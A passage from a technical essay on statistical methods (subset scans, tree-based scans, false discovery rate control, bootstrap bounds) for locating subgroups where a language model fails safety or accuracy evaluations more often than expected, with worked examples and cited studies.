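|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 100 | 2 | 5 | 2.50 | 1.58 |
| Swahili | 400 | 8 | 16 | 2.00 | 4.58 |
| Hausa | 300 | 6 | 9 | 1.50 | 4.86 |
| English | 600 | 12 | 10 | 0.83 | 2.27 |

The highest-scoring subset is Amharic, Swahili and Hausa, with 30 failures where 16 were expected. The other 11 subsets score lower, and so does each language alone. Swahili scores highest alone, at 3.09.

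To see why sorting works, suppose first that the failure rate in the slice is q times the expected rate, for some fixed q above 1. A value with c failures and b expected then adds

$$c\log q - b\,(q-1)$$

to the score. This is positive only if c/b is greater than (q − 1)/log q, a threshold that is the same for every value. So for any q, the best subset consists of the values above the threshold, which is a top segment. The expected-count score uses whichever q fits the slice best, so its best subset is a top segment too. In the example q is 30/16, or 1.875, and the threshold is 1.39. Hausa is above it and English is below.

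Neill's proof is more general and also covers Kulldorff's original score. It shows that if a subset includes one value and leaves out another with a higher priority, either dropping the first or adding the second gives a score at least as high. There are about 1.6 × 10²⁹ subsets of 97 zip codes in Allegheny County, and Neill reports in *Subset Scanning for Event and Pattern Detection* that the fast scan finds the best one in about 40 milliseconds.

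Searching over all subsets, however quickly, raises the scores that can arise by chance. If an attribute has 100 equally common values and none of them affects failures, the best single value will score about 3 by chance, but the best subset will score close to 20, because it collects every value that happened to have more failures than expected. A value with a real problem, showing 20 failures where 6 were expected, scores 10.1. This would stand out among single values, but a scan over all subsets would often miss it. In Neill's disease data, the subset scans that outperformed circular scans were restricted to neighboring places. They detected simulated outbreaks two days sooner and missed fewer than half as many. An evaluator can similarly restrict the search by grouping 100 fine topics into ten broad ones before seeing the results.

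### One attribute at a time

Sorting finds the best subset of one attribute's values, but a slice usually involves several attributes. Multidimensional subset scanning therefore optimizes one attribute at a time. It starts with a random subset of values for every attribute. It then sorts one attribute's values while holding the other attributes fixed, and keeps the highest-scoring segment that starts at the top of the sorted list. It repeats this for each attribute in turn until a full pass brings no improvement. With five attributes of six values each, a pass scores 30 slices.

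Every step raises the score or leaves it unchanged, but the search can stop at a local optimum, a slice that no change to a single attribute can improve even though a better slice exists elsewhere. Suppose an evaluation has two languages and two topics, with 20 failures expected in each combination:

| | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 40 failures | 6 failures |
| English | 6 failures | 28 failures |

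If the search starts with law and looks for the best language, it picks English. With English fixed, the best topic is law, so the search stops at "English and law", which scores 1.4. The best slice, "Swahili and medicine", scores 7.7, but the search would have to change both attributes at once to reach it. A search that starts with medicine finds this slice immediately.

The algorithm therefore runs many times from random starting points and keeps the best result. More restarts lower the risk of missing the best slice, but the output doesn't confirm that the search has found it. The p-value remains valid as long as each simulated dataset gets the same search with the same number of restarts, so a poor search reduces power but doesn't add false alarms.

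When there are dozens of attributes, discarding the uninformative ones first can make a scan faster. In *Model-free feature selection to facilitate automatic discovery of divergent subgroups*, Tadesse, Cintas and colleagues (2022) ranked 109 attributes of insurance claims by how unevenly their values were associated with the outcome. A scan of the top 20 or so found nearly the same subgroup as a scan of all 109, in about a sixteenth of the time. But because the ranking uses the outcomes, an evaluator has to repeat both the ranking and the scan in every simulated dataset.

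### The bias scan

Zhang and Neill (2017), in *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers*, used this search to find subgroups for which a classifier's predicted probabilities are too low or too high. Each case i has a predicted probability p_i and an outcome y_i, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The null hypothesis is that every prediction is right. The alternative is that in one subgroup S, the true odds are q times the predicted odds. The score for underestimated risk is

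$$\max_{q>1}\;\left[\log(q)\sum_{i\in S}y_i-\sum_{i\in S}\log(1-p_i+q\,p_i)\right].$$

In a safety evaluation, y_i marks a failure on prompt i and p_i is the failure rate expected for that prompt. If every prompt has an expected rate of 2%, a slice with 20 failures in 300 responses scores 10.4, with q = 3.5. If 110 of the 300 prompts are jailbreaks with an expected rate of 11% and the rest have an expected rate of 1%, the same slice scores only 1.3.

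When expected failure rates differ between prompts, sorting values by the ratio of observed to expected failures can miss the best subset. Sorting by Neill's priority still finds it. As q increases from 1, the score of a value with more failures than expected rises and then falls back to zero, and the value's priority is the q at which its score reaches zero.

Zhang and Neill compute a p-value with a parametric bootstrap. Instead of shuffling labels, they simulate new outcomes in which each case has the event with its predicted probability. This lets the total number of failures vary, which shuffling does not, but it also assumes the predictions are correct. If the expected rates are slightly wrong everywhere, the scan will report a subgroup as significant because of that baseline error.

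In their main experiment, Zhang and Neill compared the bias scan with a lasso, a regression that drops weak terms, applied to the classifier's errors. They simulated data with four attributes of six values each and raised the log-odds of the outcome by 1.5 for 100 cases. Both methods had a false alarm rate of 5%. When the 100 cases were spread over several related combinations of values, the bias scan detected the problem about 60% of the time and the lasso about 25%. When the cases all shared a single combination of two or three values, the lasso did better. The bias scan therefore has an advantage when a problem spans several related combinations but is too faint to notice in any one of them.

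Zhang and Neill also used data on 6,172 people to scan COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Among those with more than five prior offenses, 72% reoffended, compared with a predicted 60%. After adjusting the predictions for prior offenses, they scanned again and found that the predictions underestimated the risk for men under 25 (60% observed, 50% predicted). The predictions also overestimated the risk for 202 women who had been charged with misdemeanors and had COMPAS scores of 2, 3, 6, 9 or 10 (21% observed, 38% predicted).

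There is no obvious reason why the problem would affect scores of 3 and 6 but not 4 and 5. The p-value for this group was 0.035, so the predictions for women charged with misdemeanors may well have a problem, but the list of scores looks like the result of a search that could drop any value with too few errors. The search produced this description even though Zhang and Neill had added a penalty for complicated subgroups. When they held out half the data in various datasets, the significant subgroups had smaller errors in the held-out half, though in the same direction.

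Few safety evaluations come with a predicted failure rate for each prompt, but a simpler version of the scan uses the overall rate for every case. *Post-discovery Analysis of Anomalous Subsets* (Mulang', Ogallo and colleagues, 2021) applied this version to 337,078 patients with knee arthritis, about 4% of whom had joint replacement surgery. The scan searched five attributes and picked out patients aged 55 to 64 who lived in the West, North Central or South regions and had one of several employment statuses, including full-time work, early retirement and long-term disability. A description like this can be used directly as a rule for who belongs to the subgroup, but someone still has to work out which parts of it matter.

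### Comparing matched subgroups

The bias scan compares a subgroup's outcomes with the predictions for that subgroup, so it can't show whether teenagers get worse answers than adults who ask the same things. *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (Boxer, McFowland and Neill, 2023) introduces *conditional bias scan*, which starts from a group of interest, called the protected class. It searches for the part of that group whose treatment differs most from that of matching people outside it. If the protected class is Black people, for example, the scan can compare Black women with women who aren't Black.

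The method estimates the result each member of the group would have had if membership made no difference. To get these estimates, it models the results of everyone outside the group, giving more weight to people whose other attributes resemble those of members. It then scans the group for subgroups whose actual results differ from the estimates, and uses a permutation test to correct for searching many subgroups.

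The evaluator can choose which kind of difference the scan looks for. To search for raised false positive rates, the scan uses only cases whose true outcome was negative. In a safety evaluation, it could use only harmless prompts and look for subgroups where the model refuses more often if the user mentions being Muslim. Boxer and colleagues tested the method on 100 datasets built from the COMPAS data with biases added to known subgroups. It identified the affected people more accurately than two earlier auditing tools.

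Its weak point is the estimated comparison. If hardly any adults in the data ask about school bullying, the estimate for teenagers who do is mostly guesswork. An evaluator who writes the prompts can avoid this by giving the model every request twice, once from a teenager and once from an adult, as Khorramrouz and Levy did with group names.

### No search can promise to cover everything

Checking each attribute separately can hide a severe failure. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give the example of a classifier that accepts only Black men and white women. If the four combinations of race and gender are equally common, it accepts half of each race and half of each gender, but no Black women. A multidimensional scan that started from the whole dataset would miss this failure, because changing one attribute alone would not improve the score.

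Kearns and colleagues asked whether an algorithm could always find such subgroups efficiently. They proved that the task is computationally equivalent to weak agnostic learning, which means finding a rule that predicts labels somewhat better than chance, even if no rule fits them perfectly. If a model treats a subgroup differently, knowing who belongs to it helps predict what the model will do, so an auditor who could always find the subgroup could also always find a predictive rule.

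Learning theorists have strong evidence that this is intractable in the worst case, even for rules that only join yes-or-no conditions with "and". Under standard complexity-theory assumptions, there are datasets on which no algorithm can solve the auditing problem in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size). Sorting guarantees the best choice for only one attribute at a time, so it doesn't contradict this result.

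The claim "we searched all subgroups and found nothing" is unclear unless "all" is defined. With 30 yes-or-no attributes, there are 1,740 pairs of conditions, and a computer can check every one. But if a rule can require, forbid or ignore each attribute, there are about 200 trillion rules. SliceLine never prunes a qualifying slice, but in the worst case it prunes too few others for the search to finish. When a heuristic search finds nothing, an honest report limits the claim to that search, its number of restarts and the family of slices it covered. An evaluator can measure how much the search misses by relabeling some responses in a known slice as failures and checking whether the search finds that slice.

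The hardness result concerns the worst case, and Kearns and colleagues point out that ordinary learning methods often work on real data despite it. For a family of "and" rules, the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of attributes, even though the number of rules grows exponentially, so the amount of data is not the main obstacle either. But Kearns and colleagues measure unfairness by multiplying the gap in a subgroup by the subgroup's share of the population. A 19-point gap for 4% of users then counts the same as a gap of less than one point for 80% of them, so this measure would be poorly suited to finding rare, severe failures.

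They also criticize the bias scan for considering all possible subgroups, which they say creates a severe multiple-testing problem and risks overfitting. The bootstrap accounts for the number of subgroups when it tests whether any bias exists, but the scan can still overfit a subgroup's boundaries, as the odd list of COMPAS scores suggests.

### Scanning a tree of hazards

Many safety datasets sort prompts into broad hazards and then into specific types. A weakness could affect only phishing or every kind of fraud, and the evaluator rarely knows in advance which level to test. Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with occupations and diseases. *A tree-based scan statistic for database disease surveillance* (2003) introduced a method that tests every level together and adjusts for the number of tests. The paper applied it to deaths from silicosis, a lung disease caused by breathing silica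 dust, across a tree of occupations.

The narrowest categories are the leaves of the tree. For each broader category, or node, the evaluator adds up the observed and expected failures of the leaves below it. The evaluator then scores every node with a likelihood ratio and, as in Kulldorff's test, compares that score with the highest score from each simulated dataset. This gives every node a p-value adjusted for the whole tree.

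Suppose a taxonomy has five hazards with four types each, and 250 responses per type. A 2% tolerance predicts 5 failures for each type and 20 for each hazard. The table gives the results for fraud, assuming independent responses:

| Node | Expected failures | Observed failures | Score | p-value on its own | p-value adjusted for all 25 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 5 | 10 | 1.93 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
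| Investment scams | 5 | 9 | 1.29 | 0.07 | 0.77 |
| Identity theft | 5 | 10 | 1.93 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| Fake charities | 5 | 9 | 1.29 | 0.07 | 0.77 |
| All fraud | 20 | 38 | 6.39 | 0.0002 | 0.005 |

No type of fraud is significant after adjustment, but fraud as a whole is. The reverse can also happen. If phishing had 16 failures and the other three types had 5 each, the adjusted p-value would be about 0.002 for phishing and about 0.26 for fraud as a whole. An evaluator who tested only one level of the tree could miss one of these weaknesses.

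Pooling also helps when labels are inconsistent. Sentinel Initiative's *TreeScan Basics*, a guide from the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) system for monitoring medical product safety, notes that doctors may record the same fever-related seizure under any of three codes. Similarly, one annotator might label a fake bank email as phishing and another as identity theft. This would split the failures between the two leaves, but the fraud node would contain them all.

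The guide requires users to fix the tree before collecting data. It also advises against holding back half the data to validate findings, because that would greatly reduce statistical power. The advice against holding back data makes sense for patient records, which are limited, but an evaluator can usually write more prompts.

For years, users treated each node with a low adjusted p-value as a finding, although the theory guaranteed a limit on false alarms only when no node had a real excess. Russo, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *A tree-based scan statistic for database studies with time-to-event outcomes*, proved that the method also controls the familywise error rate for individual nodes, even when other nodes have real effects. The proof assumes that if a category has no effect, none of its leaves does either. This assumption would fail if, for example, a model were worse than the reference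 on phishing and better on investment scams by amounts that exactly canceled. Partial offsetting is probably common in safety evaluations and can hide a bad leaf inside an ordinary parent, which is another reason to test both leaves and parents.

In the best-known test on real data, *Drug safety data mining with a tree-based scan statistic*, Kulldorff, Dashevsky and colleagues (2013) looked for side effects of antifungal and diabetes drugs in the health records of three million people. Of 732 disease groupings, 24 were statistically significant, and these fell into ten categories. Five of these were known side effects, four probably reflected the reason patients were taking the drug, and one seemed worth investigating.

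Finding five known side effects is good evidence that the method detects real problems, but four of the ten signals were probably neither chance nor harm from the drug. Similarly, a safety evaluation can flag categories just because their prompts are harder, unless the expected counts already account for difficulty.

Russo and colleagues report that the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention now use tree-based scans routinely. The scans can also use trees of things other than diseases. *Applying prospective tree-temporal scan statistics to genomic surveillance data* describes scanning a family tree of pathogen genomes in New York City for branches that are suddenly growing.

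### EvalTree and the missing correction

When a benchmark has no taxonomy, a language model can help build one. *EVALTREE* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to describe the skill that each prompt tests and a second model to compute an embedding of each description. A clustering algorithm then repeatedly divides the prompts into smaller groups, down to single prompts. Finally, a language model names each group by summarizing the groups below it. In the tree for MATH, a set of competition problems, GPT-4o mini solved 75.1% of problems about counting combinations and arrangements but only 49.1% of those about using trigonometry to analyze geometric relationships.

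To list weaknesses, EvalTree works down from the top and uses a binomial test to check whether accuracy at each node is significantly below a threshold the user sets. It reports a node if this holds for the node and for all its direct children that are large enough. Otherwise it continues to the children. Checking the children prevents it from reporting algebra as a whole when only abstract algebra is weak.

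Applied to the fraud example at the 0.05 level, this rule would give a different result from the tree scan. EvalTree wouldn't report fraud as a whole, even though it has by far the strongest evidence, because investment scams and fake charities don't pass on their own. It would report phishing and identity theft as two separate weaknesses, assuming the groups below them are too small to test.

Zeng and colleagues say they don't correct for multiple comparisons and suggest allowing for this when choosing a threshold. A stricter threshold produces fewer findings, but nobody knows what error rate it gives. If the true failure rate were 2% everywhere in the example taxonomy, uncorrected tests of the 20 types would flag at least one nearly half the time.

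A tree-based scan would fit well because EvalTree builds its tree from the prompts alone, without using the model's failures. The tree can therefore stay fixed while the evaluator shuffles the failure labels, keeping prompt families together. This correction for testing many nodes needs no further calls to a language model and would hold the chance of any false finding at 5%. The scan could also report a broad node when the evidence for each of its children is too weak on its own.

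Evidence supports EvalTree even without the correction. On MATH and on a set of real chatbot conversations, Zeng and colleagues found weaknesses in one part of the data and measured performance on another. Models did worse on the weaknesses EvalTree identified than on those identified by two earlier methods. EvalTree also recovered planted weaknesses more accurately for most lengths of the weakness list. However, the experiments measured ability and user preference on models from 2023 and 2024, and safety failures are usually much rarer than wrong answers in math.

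Zeng and colleagues found one safety-related result by accident. They built a tree for Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. In a category about sensitive communication, the small models Zephyr-7B-β and Alpaca 13B ranked well above GPT-4. The category contained many toxic requests, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused. The ranking reflected a flaw in the scoring, so an evaluator should read some of the responses in a flagged node before attributing the problem to the model.

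No published study appears to have used a subset scan or a tree-based scan to test where a language model fails a safety evaluation. *Mapping the applications and methodological characteristics of the TreeScan method in pharmacovigilance* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of tree-based scans published up to May 2025. They covered drugs, vaccines and other health questions, and none concerned AI. The closest work on safety is probably Sivaraman and colleagues' search of prompts with unsafe responses, but it had no significance test. The detection rates reported for subset and tree-based scans come from health data and simulations, and may differ for prompts.

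## Flagging many subgroups with false discovery control

A scan statistic can show that a model has at least one weak spot, but a developer about to retrain the model needs a list of all its weak spots and can usually tolerate a few wrong entries.

The choice of error rate depends on how harmful a false flag is compared with a missed failure. Public accusations therefore require control of the familywise error rate (FWER), while leads for engineers require only control of the false discovery rate (FDR). Cherian and Candès (2023) use both in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*. They control the FDR when they flag groups that a model serves badly and the FWER when they certify groups that it serves adequately, because they consider a false certificate worse than a false flag.

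The evaluator should set q, the FDR they will accept, by weighing the same losses from false flags and missed failures. If a false flag wastes one day and a missed failure does as much harm as nine wasted days, a flag is worth following up as long as its chance of being false is below 90%, so a q of 20% or more is easy to justify. If the losses are reversed, a flag is worth reporting only if that chance is below 10%. In that case, q should be lower than 10%, because it limits the average over the whole list, and the last flags on a list are less reliable than the first.

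### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the standard procedure in 1995. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank k for which

$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{k}{m}\,q.$$

It then flags the slices with the k smallest p-values, or none if no rank qualifies. Here is an example with ten slices and q = 0.10:

| Rank | p-value | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | Benjamini-Yekutieli limit |
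|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.01 | 0.0034 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.02 | 0.0068 |
| 3 | 0.009 | 0.03 | 0.0102 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.04 | 0.0137 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.05 | 0.0171 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.06 | 0.0205 |
| 7 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.0239 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.0273 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.0307 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.0341 |

Benjamini-Hochberg flags six slices. A Bonferroni correction that holds the FWER at 0.10 compares every p-value with 0.10/10, or 0.01, and flags three. The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure, a stricter 2001 version of Benjamini-Hochberg, also flags three. It divides each Benjamini-Hochberg limit by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is 2.93 for ten tests.

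The limits come from a rough estimate of the share of flags that are false. If all ten slices were harmless, a cutoff of 0.041 would flag 0.41 of them on average. With six flags, the estimated false share is 0.41/6, or 6.8%. Raising the cutoff to 0.08 would add a seventh flag and bring the estimate to 11.4%, which is over the limit. That change adds 0.39 expected false flags but only one actual flag, so the seventh flag's own chance of being false is closer to 40% than to 10%.

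Because the procedure flags every slice up to the largest qualifying rank, it can flag a slice whose p-value exceeds its own limit. For example, if the fifth and sixth p-values were 0.055 and 0.058, the fifth would be above its limit of 0.05, but the procedure would flag both slices because the sixth is below its limit of 0.06.

P-values computed by shuffling can only meet the procedure's limits if there are enough shuffles. With 1,000 candidates and q = 0.10, the limit for the smallest p-value is 0.0001. But 999 shuffles can't give a p-value below 0.001, which is the limit at rank 10. The procedure would therefore flag at least ten slices or none, however strong the evidence for any one of them.

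### What a 10% rate means for one audit

FDR control limits the share of flags that are false, averaged over many audits. In any single audit, that share might be zero or a half. For independent tests, *False discovery rate control with compound p-values* (2025) gives the FDR of Benjamini-Hochberg as q times the proportion of candidates that are harmless. If four of the ten slices in the example are harmless, the FDR is 4%.

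Suppose a developer audits 100 builds of a model that has no weak slice. At q = 0.10, about ten audits will produce flags and the other 90 will not. The share of flags that are false is 100% in those ten audits and counts as zero in the rest, so the average is about 10%, as q requires, even though every flag is false.

The false discovery guarantee also applies only to the complete list of flagged slices. An evaluator who flags 40 slices and publicizes only the five most shocking has no guarantee about those five.

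The choice of candidates also affects which slices are flagged. Suppose the evaluator adds ten slices of known jailbreaks to the example, all with p-values near zero. The slice with a p-value of 0.08 moves from rank 7 of 10 to rank 17 of 20, where the limit is 0.085, and becomes a finding although its data haven't changed. Known failures are therefore best left out of the candidate list.

### Slices that share responses

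The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee holds when the tests are independent. It also holds under a form of positive dependence, which roughly means that a high failure count in one harmless slice never makes high counts in the other slices less likely.

Overlapping and nested slices usually meet this condition. If 300 of the 500 Swahili prompts are about medicine and every response has the same chance of failing, the failure rates of "Swahili" and "Swahili and medicine" have a correlation of 0.77. Cherian and Candès prove that, for pass-or-fail labels, the covariance between two slices can't be negative. Let a and b be the slices' true failure rates. A response in both slices that fails is above both averages and adds (1 − a)(1 − b) to the covariance. One that passes is below both and adds ab. Neither term can be negative.

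Dependence among the harmless slices is a bigger concern than dependence between harmless and failing ones. *The FDR-Linking Theorem* (2018) proves an upper bound on the FDR that depends only on how the harmless slices' p-values relate to each other.

Complementary slices can break the condition. If the evaluator compares prompts that mention the user's age with prompts that don't, and then makes the reverse comparison, the one-sided p-values are p and 1 − p. With only this pair, Benjamini-Hochberg at q = 0.10 still controls false discoveries, because it flags one of the two only when its p-value is at most 0.05, which happens 10% of the time if neither slice has a problem. But a candidate list usually mixes complements with overlapping slices, and neither kind of proof covers the mixture. When the dependence among harmless slices is negative, *Multiple testing under negative dependence*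 (2022) proves a limit on the false discovery rate that doesn't grow with the number of tests. At q = 0.10 that limit is 55%, though the paper describes it as quite conservative.

A fixed reference, such as a 2% tolerance, avoids this problem. Disjoint slices then have independent results, and overlapping ones have positively related results.

Benjamini-Hochberg has weaker support for two-sided tests, which look for differences in both directions, than for one-sided tests. *A Dimension-Free Bound on the FDR of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure* (2026) reports that Dobriban has shown the FDR can exceed the procedure's level when two-sided tests are correlated. In 2023, Cherian and Candès had reported a widespread belief that the procedure controls the FDR for these tests. A safety evaluator normally cares about excess failures, and so can use one-sided tests.

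Under arbitrary dependence, the FDR of Benjamini-Hochberg can exceed q by the factor that Benjamini-Yekutieli corrects for. For 1,000 slices that factor is 7.5, so a nominal 10% could in theory be 75%. Large violations seem hard to produce with realistic data, and the correction greatly reduces power. Bonferroni is also valid under any dependence, and it controls the FDR because it controls the FWER. With 1,000 candidates, Benjamini-Yekutieli has a looser p-value threshold than Bonferroni only if it flags at least eight slices. Bonferroni is therefore the better choice for evaluators who expect a handful of findings and want a guarantee without assumptions about dependence. Procedures based on e-values, another measure of evidence, can also control the FDR under any dependence.

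### Bootstrap p-values and simultaneous bounds

The method of Cherian and Candès needs only a model's outputs on data that the developer did not use to train it. For each slice, the evaluator states a tolerance ε and tests whether the slice's failure rate exceeds the reference rate by more than ε. The steps are:

1. Draw n responses at random from the n in the evaluation, with replacement, and recompute how far each slice's failure rate lies from the reference.
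2. Repeat this several hundred times and record how far each recomputed gap is from the original one.
3. Divide the median size of these deviations by 0.674 to get a standard error s for each slice.
4. Compute the p-value from the normal distribution as

$$p=1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\hat\varepsilon-\varepsilon}{s}\right),$$

where ε̂ is the observed gap and Φ is the normal distribution function.
5. Apply Benjamini-Hochberg to the p-values.

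Cherian and Candès prove that this controls the FDR in large samples if the reference rate is known in advance and either the slices are disjoint or the labels are binary. The binary case suits safety evaluations because it lets slices overlap in any way. They expect this control to hold when the reference rate comes from the same data. In tests on census data, the FDR stayed well below the intended 10%, in large part because few harmless groups were exactly at the tolerance, where false flags are most likely.

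The normal approximation understates the evidence when failures are rare. Four failures in 20 responses, against a known rate of 1%, have an exact binomial p-value of about 0.00004. The bootstrap formula gives about 0.02, because a small sample with a high failure rate also has a large standard error. If the pass-or-fail labels are independent, the evaluator should use exact p-values in the last step.

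Cherian and Candès also provide confidence bounds that hold for all slices at once, even for an infinite family such as every range of prompt lengths. The family must have finite VC dimension, a limit on how flexibly its rules can divide the data. In each bootstrap sample, the method scales each slice's deviation for the slice's size and records the largest. It then uses a high percentile of these maximums to set the margin for every slice.

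One demonstration examined 1,275 ranges of the input to a predictor that was meant to be right 90% of the time. With 95% confidence, no range of length 1 had a success rate below 80.2%, and none of length 2 had one below 83.0%. An evaluator can pick the most worrying range after seeing the results and still use its bound, because the bounds already account for that choice.

This freedom comes with wider margins for small slices. In the recommended version, halving a slice's size makes its margin about 1.4 times as wide, but below a minimum share of the data, such as 1%, each halving makes it four times as wide. In small samples, the bounds can also hold somewhat less often than intended. In simulated audits with 100 to 1,600 data points, bounds meant to all hold at once 90% of the time did so 81% to 91% of the time.

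### Gaps larger than a stated tolerance

Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, compute p-values without resampling. Their method starts with equal weights on all responses and finds the smallest change in weights that would lower the slice's failure rate until the gap equals the tolerance. A larger change is stronger evidence that the true gap exceeds the tolerance.

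For pass-or-fail labels, this reduces to a formula that needs no search. If a slice has c failures among n responses and the highest permitted failure rate is t, the test statistic is

$$T=2\left[c\log\frac{c/n}{t}+(n-c)\log\frac{1-c/n}{1-t}\right]$$

when c/n is above t, and zero otherwise. The p-value for a positive T is half the probability that a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom exceeds it.

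The earlier slice had 20 failures in 300 responses, against a reference rate of 2%. With a tolerance of two percentage points, the permitted rate is 4%, T is 4.66, and the p-value is 0.015, close to the exact binomial value of 0.019. The bootstrap formula gives 0.032. With no tolerance, the p-value from T is 0.0000025. The evidence that the slice's failure rate exceeds 2% is therefore very strong, but the evidence that it exceeds 4% is moderate. Testing only for a difference from 2% doesn't show whether the excess is larger than the tolerance.

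Tang and colleagues prove false discovery rate control only for disjoint groups with a known reference rate. Cherian and Candès's argument for overlapping groups should also apply to Tang and colleagues' statistic, since the statistics in both papers rise with a group's failure rate and agree in large samples. In simulations with 2,000 to 8,000 data points, 95% confidence regions based on empirical likelihood contained the true value 94% to 95% of the time, compared with 89% to 93% for the bootstrap.

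*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) addresses groups close to the tolerance with a strict test for formal findings of a violation and two more sensitive tests for early warnings. The strict test assumes a gap exactly equal to the tolerance, which is the hardest case, so it has at most the stated error rate for any smaller gap. The early-warning tests deliberately allow more false alarms near the tolerance.

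They simulated audits of 26 disjoint groups with about 38 observations each and applied Benjamini-Hochberg at level q = 5%. When every group was exactly at the tolerance, the strict test flagged at least one group in 5% of audits, while the two early-warning tests did so in 27% and 90%. When half the groups exceeded the tolerance by a moderate amount, the more sensitive early-warning test found 58% of them and the strict test found 19%, but 15.5% of the early-warning test's flags were false, compared with 4.4% for the strict test. An evaluator who wants more warnings could keep the strict test and raise q, which would still give a list with a stated error rate.

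In their analysis of COMPAS, the American tool that predicts reoffending, high-risk predictions were correct more often for Black defendants than for white ones, by at least 2.5 percentage points with 90% confidence. This gap is a violation if the tolerance is one point but not if it is three.

### Decoys in place of p-values

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, apply this kind of screening to a language model with a procedure called JANUS. JANUS starts from a fixed list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question is long. For each property, it takes the model's error rate on examples with the property and subtracts the error rate on examples without it. To find out how large such differences get by chance, it shuffles a property's yes and no labels among the examples. The shuffled properties are decoys with the same group sizes as the real ones but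 no connection to the errors.

With L real properties and K decoys, the estimated false discovery proportion at a threshold τ is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{FDP}}(\tau)=\frac{(L/K)\,D(\tau)}{\max(1,R(\tau))},$$

where R(τ) and D(τ) are the numbers of real properties and decoys with a difference of at least τ in either direction. For example, if six of 10 real properties and 10 of 200 decoys pass, the estimate is (10/200 × 10)/6, or 8.3%. JANUS uses the lowest threshold at which the estimate is no more than 10%. It then checks each selected property on a holdout set, and confirms it only if the difference has the same direction and is at least ten percentage points.

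Repantis and colleagues ran three audits of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. These concerned wrong answers, not unsafe ones. In the controlled audit, the model had to find a renewal code in a set of linked tables. Some questions took a single lookup to get from a project to its code and others took three. The model answered 102 of 160 questions correctly, and JANUS confirmed six of ten properties:

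| Property | Error rate with it | Error rate without it | Difference in discovery set (points) | Difference in holdout set (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long chain of lookups | 65.0% | 7.5% | +67 | +48 |
| Long chain, indirect question | 72.5% | 24.2% | +55 | +42 |
| Long chain, indirect question, confusing rows | 70.0% | 31.4% | +44 | +34 |
| Long chain, confusing rows | 62.5% | 27.5% | +27 | +42 |
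| Long chain, tables written as running text | 57.5% | 29.2% | +27 | +30 |
| Needed rows near the end of their tables | 22.5% | 50.0% | −25 | −30 |

Benjamini-Hochberg at q = 0.10, using exact permutation p-values, selected the same six subgroups. An uncorrected test at the 0.05 level selected only four. The uncorrected test was stricter because, with six flags among ten tests, the Benjamini-Hochberg limit is 0.06. A correction for multiple tests can therefore be more lenient than the usual cutoff when many candidates have low p-values.

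The other audits used samples from two public benchmarks. MuSiQue has questions that require several facts, and LongBench v2 tests understanding of long documents. Neither JANUS nor Benjamini-Hochberg confirmed any of the seven properties on MuSiQue or the 41 on LongBench v2. SliceLine, the search for high-error combinations, found LongBench v2 slices with error rates of 85% to 93%, compared with 51% overall.

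Repantis and colleagues then counted the procedure's false reports by shuffling the errors so that no real pattern remained and repeating the audit 50,000 times. They measured its power by simulating audits of the same size in which one property raised the error rate from 40% to 50%.

| Audit | Examples (discovery/holdout) | JANUS confirms something when no pattern exists | Benjamini-Hochberg with the same holdout rule | JANUS confirms a true 10-point difference |
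|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | 80/80 | 3.3% | 1.4% | 3.3% |
| MuSiQue | 75/75 | 2.6% | 1.6% | 3.7% |
| LongBench v2 | 55/60 | 8.5% | 1.4% | 1.5% |

The high false-report rate on LongBench v2 comes largely from having too few decoys. With 41 properties and 100 decoys, each decoy that passes counts as 0.41 of a false finding. A single real property can therefore pass only if its difference is larger than every decoy's, which makes the estimated false share zero. But when there are no true differences, the largest of 141 similar chance differences belongs to a real property about 29% of the time (41/141). The observed rate before the holdout check was 23%, probably lower because some properties overlap.

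Increasing the number of decoys from 100 to 1,000 cut confirmed false reports from 8.4% to 3.7% in a separate run. Counting one extra decoy at every threshold would also prevent an estimate of zero, just as adding one to the numerator and denominator does for the Monte Carlo p-value. Repantis and colleagues say that JANUS has no FDR guarantee and that they haven't shown it to be better than Benjamini-Hochberg. Exact permutation p-values were available for every property they tested, so there is little reason to use decoys in an audit like this. Decoys would be more useful for a score whose p-value is hard to calculate.

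### Reading an empty list

The empty lists for the two public benchmarks are very weak evidence about Claude Haiku 4.5. An audit of that size would miss a true ten-point difference more than 96% of the time. To be detected 80% of the time, a difference had to be about 37 points in the MuSiQue setup and 47 in the LongBench setup. More data would not fully solve this, because the holdout rule requires an observed difference of at least ten points. A property with a true difference of exactly ten would pass only about half the time, however many examples the evaluator collected.

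When an audit flags no slices, its report should therefore state the failure rates it would probably have caught. Suppose an evaluator tests 100 slices of 300 independent responses each against a reference rate of 2%, with q = 0.10. If only one slice has a problem, it needs a p-value of about 0.001 or less to be flagged, which takes 16 failures. The audit would almost certainly flag a slice with a 10% failure rate. It would miss a slice with a 6% failure rate about 28% of the time, and one with a 4% failure rate about 85% of the time.

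A slice that isn't flagged hasn't been shown to be safe. In the same audit, a slice with six failures has an observed failure rate of exactly 2%, but after a Bonferroni correction for 100 slices, the 95% upper bound on its true rate is about 6%. An evaluator who wants to claim that every group is safe enough has to report these upper bounds or the simultaneous ones from Cherian and Candès.

### Grouping redundant flags

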